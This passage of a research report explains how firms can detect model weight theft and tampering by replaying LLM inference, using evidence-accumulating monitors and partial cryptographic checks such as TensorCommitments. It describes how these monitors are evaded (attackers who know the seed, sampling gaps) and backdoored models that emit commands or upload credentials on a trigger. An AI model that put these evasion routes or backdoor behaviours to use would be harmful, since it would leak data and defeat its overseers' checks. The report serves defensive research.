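The trusted machine already has the server's reply, so it can check all the tokens in parallel instead of generating them again one at a time. Parallel processing typically handles three to ten times as many tokens per second as generation does, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

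Untampered machines occasionally produce different tokens from the same input, because tiny rounding differences can change which token is chosen when two have almost equal scores. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured these harmless mismatches on four models. They affected only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens, but between 41% and 87% of replies contained at least one, so an alarm for every mismatch would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

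The gap between the two highest scores provides better evidence. Roughly 10% to 40% of tokens differed between honest machines when the gap was smallest, but fewer than 0.1% did when it was largest. A mismatch is therefore much more suspicious when one token scored far above the rest than when the top two were nearly tied.

### Adding up evidence over many replies

Rinberg and colleagues designed their test to catch an attacker who controls a server and leaks the model's weights by encoding them in the word choices of the model's replies. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test limited the hidden information to less than 0.5% of what a reply could otherwise carry. With that limit, an attacker who could have copied a one-terabyte model in about a day would need more than 200 days.

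The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1%, while its list of contributions gives 0.01%. The difference matters on a busy server. Even at 0.01% per token, the check would flag about one in 20 honest 500-token replies.

The October 2026 follow-up by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues addresses this by combining evidence from many replies. They first measure how often honest replies contain a suspicious mismatch. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each reply by

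1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the reply contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is an upper estimate of how often this happens in honest replies, and *λ* controls how strongly the monitor reacts.

Suppose *q* is 0.1 and *λ* is 2. A reply with a suspicious mismatch multiplies the score by 2.8, and a reply without one multiplies it by 0.8. If one honest reply in ten has a mismatch, the average multiplier is 1, so the score does not grow on average. If a compromised server produces mismatches in half of its replies, the score passes 200 after about 13 replies. As long as *q* is at least the true mismatch rate for honest replies, the probability that an honest server ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring continues.

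The real monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch, and adjusts *λ* as it runs. Its overall chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, allowing for errors in estimating *q*. This guarantee fails if the kinds of request or the server's software change, so the firm would have to recalibrate the monitor after an upgrade.

The researchers tested it on series of 250 replies, with two kinds of attacker. One didn't know the seed, while the other knew it and could therefore hide information only where two tokens were nearly tied.

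| Model | Seed unknown: median replies before alarm | Seed known, slowest leak: series caught | Seed known, fastest leak: series caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 5.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% |

The monitor caught every series from the attacker who didn't know the seed, and it raised no false alarms. The seed also needs protection, because the monitor was less reliable against the attacker who knew it. In that case it worked well on two models but almost never worked on the other two, which have more harmless mismatches even when one token clearly scores highest.

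Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the earlier method from Rinberg and colleagues by raising an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It missed every series from the attacker without the seed and flagged every corresponding honest one. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine results over time, but it shows why single-token alarms are unsuitable for long-term monitoring.

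### Checking part of the calculation

A firm that rents computing power may not have a second machine large enough to replay the model's computation. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the server proves that it performed selected parts of the computation correctly.

While the server writes a reply, it records the intermediate results from the model's layers. It then sends the customer a commitment, a short cryptographic tag that stops the server from changing those results later. After receiving the commitment, the customer chooses which layers to check. The server returns some of those layers' results with proofs that they match the commitment, and the customer recalculates a small part of each chosen layer.

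On LLaMA2-13B, TensorCommitments added 0.97% to the server's time, and the customer's check took 12 milliseconds without a GPU. In tests with altered calculations and prompts, its detection accuracy was 96.0%, compared with 82.6% for TOPLOC, an earlier method that checks only the final layer's results and requires the customer to rerun the model. A full cryptographic proof detected every attack but took the server about 13 minutes per reply, compared with a tenth of a second for TensorCommitments.

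The method that needs less computation can miss tampering because it checks only a sample. Suppose the customer has a 50% chance of selecting an altered layer, and 1% of that layer's checkable values are wrong. Checking 100 of the layer's values when it is selected would detect the tampering about 32% of the time. The customer also has to choose layers partly at random, since an attacker who knew which ones the customer would check could alter the others.

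### What replay can detect besides theft

The two replay studies are about stolen weights, but Rinberg and colleagues point out that the same comparison also flags bugs and other departures from the expected model. They cite work by Karvonen and colleagues that could distinguish a 4-bit copy of a model from the reference almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Replay should therefore be good at detecting when a server has substituted a cheaper model.

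Replay should also catch a forced command if the trusted machine checks a reply that contains it. Suppose an intruder adds a Lazarus edit to the model in the server's memory. When the trigger appears, the edited model writes a command that the approved model would almost certainly not have written, so replaying that request would show obvious mismatches. Replaying requests without the trigger would probably reveal nothing, because the edited model behaves almost exactly like the original on them.

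The share of replies a firm replays matters more for detecting altered behaviour than for detecting theft. A thief has to hide information in very many replies, which gives the monitor time to collect evidence, but a harmful command may need to appear only once. If the firm replays a random 1% of replies, it has a 1% chance of checking any particular reply and a 63% chance of checking at least one of 100 corrupted replies. Replaying every reply that contains a command would be safer, especially if the agent waits for the result before running the command.

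The trusted machine must also build its own input from the user's request and the approved system prompt and template. If it uses the text the server reports, the replay won't detect an altered system prompt, because the approved model will respond to that prompt in the same way as the server's model.

Replay requires the weights, so customers of a closed model can't do it themselves. A match also doesn't show that the approved model is safe. If the firm has approved one of the agents Pallakonda and colleagues trained, the trusted machine will reproduce the credential upload along with the rest of the reply, and every token may match.

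Backdoors that depend on the type of chip could be a partial exception. If the server and the trusted machine use different chips, such a backdoor may activate on only one of them, and the replies would then differ even though the weights are the same. The firm would notice only if it replayed an affected request and didn't dismiss the mismatch as a harmless difference between the chips.
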